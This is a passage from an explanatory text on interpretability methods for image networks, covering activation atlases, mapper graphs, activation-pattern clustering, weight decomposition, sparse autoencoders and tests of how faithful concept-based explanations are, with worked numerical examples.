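Activations inside the outline can still depend on the rest of the image, so Yan and colleagues also disrupted the marked part and, separately, other areas of similar size. Training encouraged the concept's score to fall when they disrupted the marked part and to stay steady when they disrupted the other areas.

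On six collections, EA-CBM scored 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points higher than the best of twelve earlier models on a standard measure of concept location. It still led when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and outlines. However, people have to choose and outline the parts, so the method can't reveal a feature that nobody labeled.

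## Mapping patterns of neurons across many images

In GoogLeNet, one pattern of channels seems to respond to the white teeth and pink mouth of a great white shark. A photograph of a shark can show this pattern and where it occurs, but only other photographs can show that it also responds to the red stitching on a baseball. One photograph also can't show how common a pattern is or how many classes depend on it. Researchers therefore collect activation vectors from thousands or millions of images and look for structure among them.

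### Activation atlases

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the source of the shark example, presents a layer's common patterns as one large map of small pictures. Making an atlas takes five steps:

1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet photographs through the network, and take one activation vector from a random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Lay the vectors out on a flat map with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
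3. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Synthesise a picture for each average, starting from noise.
5. Estimate which class each cell supports most.

Step 4 resembles the search for a picture that excites a single filter, but now the picture has to excite many channels in the right proportions. If v is the cell's average and h is the activation vector that the picture produces, the search maximises

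(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product multiplied by the cosine similarity raised to the power n. For a target of (1, 1), responses of (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same dot product, 4. Their cosine similarities are 0.71 and 1, so the second response scores higher.

Step 5 multiplies each vector by the gradient of a class's logit and adds up the products, much as HiResCAM does at one position of one image. The atlas shows the average of these sums over all the vectors in the cell, so a pattern that supports a class in some photographs and counts against it in others may seem to have little effect.

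In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, one corner of the atlas shows parts of mammals' heads. The area below it shows fur, then legs on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and water. The water patterns support classes such as "starfish" and "hippopotamus", although no animal appears in the synthesised pictures. A later layer combines some of these patterns. For example, the middle layer has separate patterns for sand and water, which both support "sandbar", but the later layer has a single pattern for the two together.

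### Fireboats, sharks and baseballs

An atlas can also show which patterns two classes share. In a middle layer, the patterns that support "fireboat" form separate clusters that look like windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat". Patterns for buildings also support "streetcar", while patterns for water support "fireboat", so the surroundings help the network tell them apart. A heatmap of one fireboat could highlight the windows without showing that they are stronger evidence for a streetcar. The researchers picked these examples by hand to keep the article short, and other classes may not separate as clearly.

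To compare two classes, they arranged the patterns by how much more each one supported the first class than the second. Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" brought up the pattern with the teeth and the stitching, which also supported "baseball". They therefore predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would make the network label it a shark. With a small baseball in the picture, the top label did become "great white shark", and with a larger one it became "baseball".

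The researchers then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs for each pair of classes they had examined. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 of 5 photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the picture on the patch mattered and not just the area it covered.

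The success rate is modest, and computer-optimised patches fool networks far more reliably. But people devised these patches from the atlas before testing them, so its pictures contained information about the network. The tests covered only GoogLeNet, and not every pair of classes yielded a working patch.

### What the layout hides

Flattening vectors of several hundred numbers onto a page inevitably distorts some distances, so two very different vectors may end up in the same cell. If one is (4, 0) and the other is (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), a combination that neither photograph produced. A picture synthesised from this average shows something the network may never have detected.

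The size of the grid cells also affects the map, as bar width affects a histogram. Large cells can average away a rare pattern. UMAP and its main alternative, t-SNE, can give different layouts of the same vectors, and so can different settings of either method. The researchers also tried grouping the vectors with ordinary clustering methods, but judged the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

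An activation atlas contains only patterns that occur in the sampled photographs. A million activation vectors were more than necessary for ImageNet, and 100,000 were often enough. But an atlas made from animal photographs won't show how a network responds to X-rays, however many photographs are sampled. Atlases of two layers, or of two similar networks, are also hard to compare because the same pattern can appear in a different place on each.

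### Mapper graphs

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, avoided the flat layout by grouping the vectors in their original space. They used mapper, a method from topology that summarises a cloud of points as a graph:

1. Collect one activation vector from each image.
2. Calculate the length of each vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.
3. Divide the range of lengths into overlapping slices.
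4. Cluster the vectors within each slice, and draw each cluster as a node.
5. Connect two nodes if their clusters share any vectors.

Nodes can share vectors only because the slices overlap. Here is a small example with two channels:

| Vector | Horse channel | Deer channel | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 3.2 |

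Suppose the first slice runs from 1 to 2.5 and the second from 2 to 3.5, and the clustering links vectors up to 1.2 apart. In the first slice, A is close to both B and C, so the three form one cluster. The second slice doesn't contain A, and its two clusters, B with D and C with E, are too far apart to merge. The first cluster shares B with one pair and C with the other, so the graph forks. The fork shows that horses and deer produce similar weak responses but different strong ones.

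Rathore and colleagues applied this method to 300,000 ImageNet photographs, using GoogLeNet and 70 slices. In a middle layer, one node contained 381 vectors, and its top three classes were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". Two branches led away from it, one containing animals' legs and the other containing human faces from photographs with many different labels. These branches help explain the mixed node, since photographs of rugby players show both legs and faces.

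When the researchers marked the same vectors on UMAP and t-SNE layouts, the points were scattered, with no visible fork. They also compared the branches with about 86,000 neighbouring vectors, and the branches were still separate. This second check makes it less likely that the fork was an artifact of the settings, but it covered only one fork, which they had already picked out.

Purvine and colleagues built mapper graphs for a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used 50,000 training images, 40 slices and an overlap of 25%. In the last convolutional layer, short vectors from several classes filled the centre of the graph, and longer vectors formed branches extending outwards, each from a single class. The classes were less separated in earlier layers. The separation appeared one layer earlier when they chose positions whose receptive fields contained mostly the object or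 mostly the background.

They suggest that the background is therefore important for separating the classes. But the images are only 32 pixels wide, so a late neuron's receptive field can include much of the object even when most of the field is background.

To measure the separation, they gave each node a purity of 1 divided by the number of classes in it. Purity rose towards the later layers. The measure is crude, though, because a node with 99 horses and one deer has the same purity, ½, as a node with 50 of each.

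Any accurate network will separate classes to some extent in its late layers, because the final classifier depends on it. The fork between legs and faces is more informative, since ImageNet has no class for either. The graphs stayed much the same when Purvine and colleagues added a little noise to the images, and similar branches appeared in AlexNet and two versions of Inception. But they set the number of slices and the overlap by hand. In the small example above, raising the linking distance from 1.2 to 1.5 would connect B to C in the second slice and remove the fork.

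### Grouping whole images

An atlas or mapper graph usually takes one position from each image, so it can miss patterns elsewhere in that image. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) instead summarise each channel over the whole image and group images with similar summaries into neural activation patterns.

The groups depend on how each channel is summarized. Using only the maximum gives a lot of weight to a strong response in a small area, while using only the average gives it too little. For example, responses of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both average 1, although the first is strong in one place and the second is faint everywhere. Adding the standard deviation separates them, since it is 1.73 for the first and 0 for the second.

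In an early layer of Inception-v3, using the maximum put photographs with an artificial white background in the same group as photographs that contained bright areas. Using the average and standard deviation together put most of the photographs with artificial backgrounds in a separate group.

Before grouping the images, the method divides each channel by its largest absolute value so that channels with large values don't dominate. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then determines the number of groups and leaves out images that fit none of them.

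One group of images in a late layer of a ResNet-50 showed people holding fish. This led Bäuerle and colleagues to look at the training photographs for "tench", almost all of which show someone holding the fish. The BagNet heatmaps had highlighted fingers, a sign of the same problem. The group of images also shows that the fingers recur across photographs, which a heatmap of a single photograph cannot show.

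This summary discards positions, so the groups can't show where a pattern occurred. The groups also depend on which images are sampled. The method usually finds more and finer groups with more images, and a group of night scenes appeared in one network's training images but not in its test images. Eight machine-learning practitioners mostly agreed on what a selection of the groups showed, but Bäuerle and colleagues caution that people can agree on a name that doesn't describe what the network responds to.

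### Patterns in the weights

The connections between filters are already present in their weights, before the network processes any image. Praggastis and colleagues studied them with singular value decomposition. They wrote each filter as one row of a table, so VGG16's conv5_3 layer becomes a table of 512 rows with 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights each. The decomposition is

W = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is an input pattern, and the matching column of U is the combination of channels it produces. The matching singular value in S is the strength of that response.

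Two filters with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) turn an input of (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as strong, but leave an input of (1, −1) unchanged. The singular values of their weight matrix are therefore 3 and 1. The filters are highly correlated, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and together they strengthen what their two inputs have in common, an effect you can't see by looking at either filter alone.

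To connect the input patterns to classes, Praggastis and colleagues measured each pattern's average strength in many images. They called a pattern significant for a class if it was strong in at least a set share of the class's images, usually 75%. In the second layer of a small network for handwritten digits, some patterns were significant for all ten digits and others for only a few. In a middle layer of VGG16, synthesised pictures for patterns tied to living things had softer edges than those for patterns tied to vehicles.

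The weights show which input patterns the layer can strengthen, but not how often those patterns occur or what they look like in a photograph. Praggastis and colleagues still needed images to interpret the patterns. The method also covers each layer only before ReLU is applied, and ReLU can remove part of the result.

This decomposition also requires the input patterns to be at right angles to one another, and the number that have an effect can't exceed the layer's number of filters. If a network fits more concepts into a layer than the layer has channels, the decomposition can't give every concept its own pattern.

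### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. It assumes that every concept corresponds to a direction in the layer, and that only a few concepts are present at any position. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used this form:

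f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector of one image patch, f lists the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Training requires no labels. For CLIP, the autoencoder expanded vectors of 768 numbers into 24,576 features.

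The second term matters because a long list of features allows many ways to rebuild the same vector. Suppose a layer has two channels and the list contains three features: fur in the direction (1, 0), ear in the direction (0, 1) and muzzle in the direction (0.71, 0.71). The vector (3, 3) could be 3 units of fur plus 3 of ear, a total of 6, or 4.24 units of muzzle. The penalty favours the muzzle description because its total is smaller. This is useful if the patch shows a muzzle, but if it shows both fur and an ear, the description is wrong even though the reconstruction is perfect.

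People work out what a feature means from the images in which it responds most strongly. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to both photographs and cartoons of crashes. Another responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu. The closest features they found in DINOv2, which was trained without text, did not match these ideas reliably. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training with text, as in CLIP, encourages abstract features. But a few searches by hand can't rule out that DINOv2 spreads the same idea over several features.

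### Changing a feature to test it

With an autoencoder, researchers can also change one feature and see whether the output changes. Stevens and colleagues used the following steps:

1. Encode the activation vector and reconstruct it.
2. Save the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the chosen feature, for example by setting it to zero.
4. Decode the changed list of features.
5. Add the saved error back.
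6. Run the rest of the network and compare the outputs.

Without step 5, the output might change simply because the reconstruction was imperfect.

In a photograph that CLIP labelled "blue jay", the patches on the wing strongly activated a feature for blue feathers. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the label changed to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. A heatmap could have highlighted the wing, but it could not have shown that the label depended on the wing's colour. In DINOv2, the researchers suppressed a sand feature throughout a beach scene. A patch-by-patch classifier then labelled the sand "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the other patches hardly changed.

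These examples are better evidence of causation than a gallery of similar photographs. But the researchers found the features by exploring and showed individual cases instead of success rates. They also intervened in a late layer, a few steps before the output.

Later work shows that the same kind of test can fail. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a photograph of a girl eating a cookie. Removing a "chocolate" direction from the patches showing the cookie in DINOv2 changed the description to a sandwich. In models based on CLIP, changing selected patches often had no effect. When all the patches were changed to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog, the description was of a person in a blue jacket beside a fence.

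Removing a concept seems safer than adding one. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), which builds sparse features into CLIP's training, reports that suppressing a concept's strongest features removed that concept from the generated text. Boosting another concept's features steered the text towards that concept, but risked corrupting the model. An artificially high value may produce activations that the later layers did not receive in training.

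The location of a feature's response can also mislead. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes features in CLIP that respond at one patch because of evidence elsewhere in the image. To find that evidence, the researchers used attribution to score each patch by its influence on the feature. Restoring the highest-scoring patches recovered the feature's response much better than restoring the patches where the feature was strongest. A map of a sparse feature, like an ordinary activation map, may therefore highlight a patch that doesn't contain the cause of the response.

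Even a feature with the right direction may not work as its name suggests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model with known features to point out that an autoencoder can learn the correct direction and still fail to activate it when the concept is present. Comparing directions would not reveal this failure. The paper's test is to switch off the matched feature and check that the intended output falls while the other outputs do not change.

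### Good reconstructions, unclear features

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct a layer's activations well also have understandable features. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three image collections, which gave 27 combinations.

For each feature examined, a program divided images that strongly activated the feature into 4 × 4 grids and described every square in words. A language model used the descriptions and the feature's values for five images to guess what the feature detected. It then predicted the feature's values in ten more images, five of them chosen at random, using only this guess and descriptions of those images. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. The table gives the ranges across the nine combinations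 for each kind of autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Share of features active | Variation reproduced (R²) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty as above | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks features one by one | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

All of them reproduced their layers well, and none had an average score above 0.43. The standard version was hardly sparse, with half its features active at once. Most of the usual measures of quality also gave conflicting results. In particular, the score was unrelated to a measure of whether a feature's images resemble each other.

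Low scores may be partly due to the procedure, because describing a square in words leaves out much of what it shows. The descriptions did contain relevant information, since shuffling them lowered the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01 in one setting. In a survey, scores from people and from the language model correlated at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the 95% interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

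### Names that depend on the images

A feature's name also depends on the images researchers use to choose it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet-18, using two different parts of the Broden collection. Of 123 channels, 60 received very different labels. One was labeled a pool-table detector with the first set of images and a horse detector with the second.

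A channel with two meanings could cause such a result, but the label from one set of photographs usually scored below the 0.04 cutoff on the other, so the second meaning was mostly too weak to count. Only the photographs had changed between the two tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to those the network was trained on.

The researchers also question whether networks use the named concepts at all. An explanation of "bathroom" might list a toilet, a shower and a bathtub, which suggests that the network detects these objects first. But when the researchers trained simple classifiers on a network's activations, these objects were harder to recognise than the bathroom itself. On a measure of detection accuracy, the median score was 7.6% across all the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. This makes some explanations doubtful but doesn't disprove them, because a network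 could combine a weak sign of a bathtub with many other weak signs.

### From concepts to the answer

If concepts explain an answer, it should be possible to work out the answer from them. In 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested this with a simple sum:

Ŝ_c = Σₖ α[c, k] Pₖ

Pₖ is the strength of concept k in the image, and α[c, k] is its stated importance for class c. If an ear has a strength of 2 and an importance of 3, and fur has a strength of 1 and an importance of 1, the predicted logit for "dog" is 7. Kumar and Ahuja calculate such a logit for every class, convert the logits to probabilities and compare these with the network's own:

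error = ½ Σ |p_c − p̂_c|

The error is 0 if the probabilities match and 1 if they have nothing in common. For true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and predictions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2.

The researchers first tested their measure on explanations of known quality. They used the network's own final weights as a perfect explanation, then made it worse by randomising the importances of the concepts, and then the concepts as well. Their measure gave the perfect explanation an error of 0 and the randomised ones large errors. One earlier measure gave a perfect score even when the importances were random, because it never used them. Another rated a completely random explanation above the perfect one on some metrics.

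The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts for each class.

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CRAFT's concepts usually pointed to the right class but reflected the network's confidence poorly. The sparse autoencoder came closest, but its error was still considerable. MCD did better than the autoencoder in a network that predicts attributes of faces, matching 96.6% of the answers compared with 81.9%.

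Part of the problem is that most of these methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. The concepts for "dog" may behave unpredictably in a photograph of a piano, but the sum still uses them to calculate a "dog" logit for it. Someone who only wants to know which parts of a dog mattered may not need that logit. However, the test covers only the final layer, where it should be easiest to pass because the network itself uses a weighted sum there.

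Using more concepts doesn't always help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as Kumar and Ahuja added concepts, then levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first, then fluctuated, and several other methods barely improved or got worse.

People also have trouble with explanations that use many concepts. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues with 125 participants, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation had 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when it had 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. With 8 concepts, they predicted the network's answer correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example images. The results varied so much between participants that this difference is little or no advantage.
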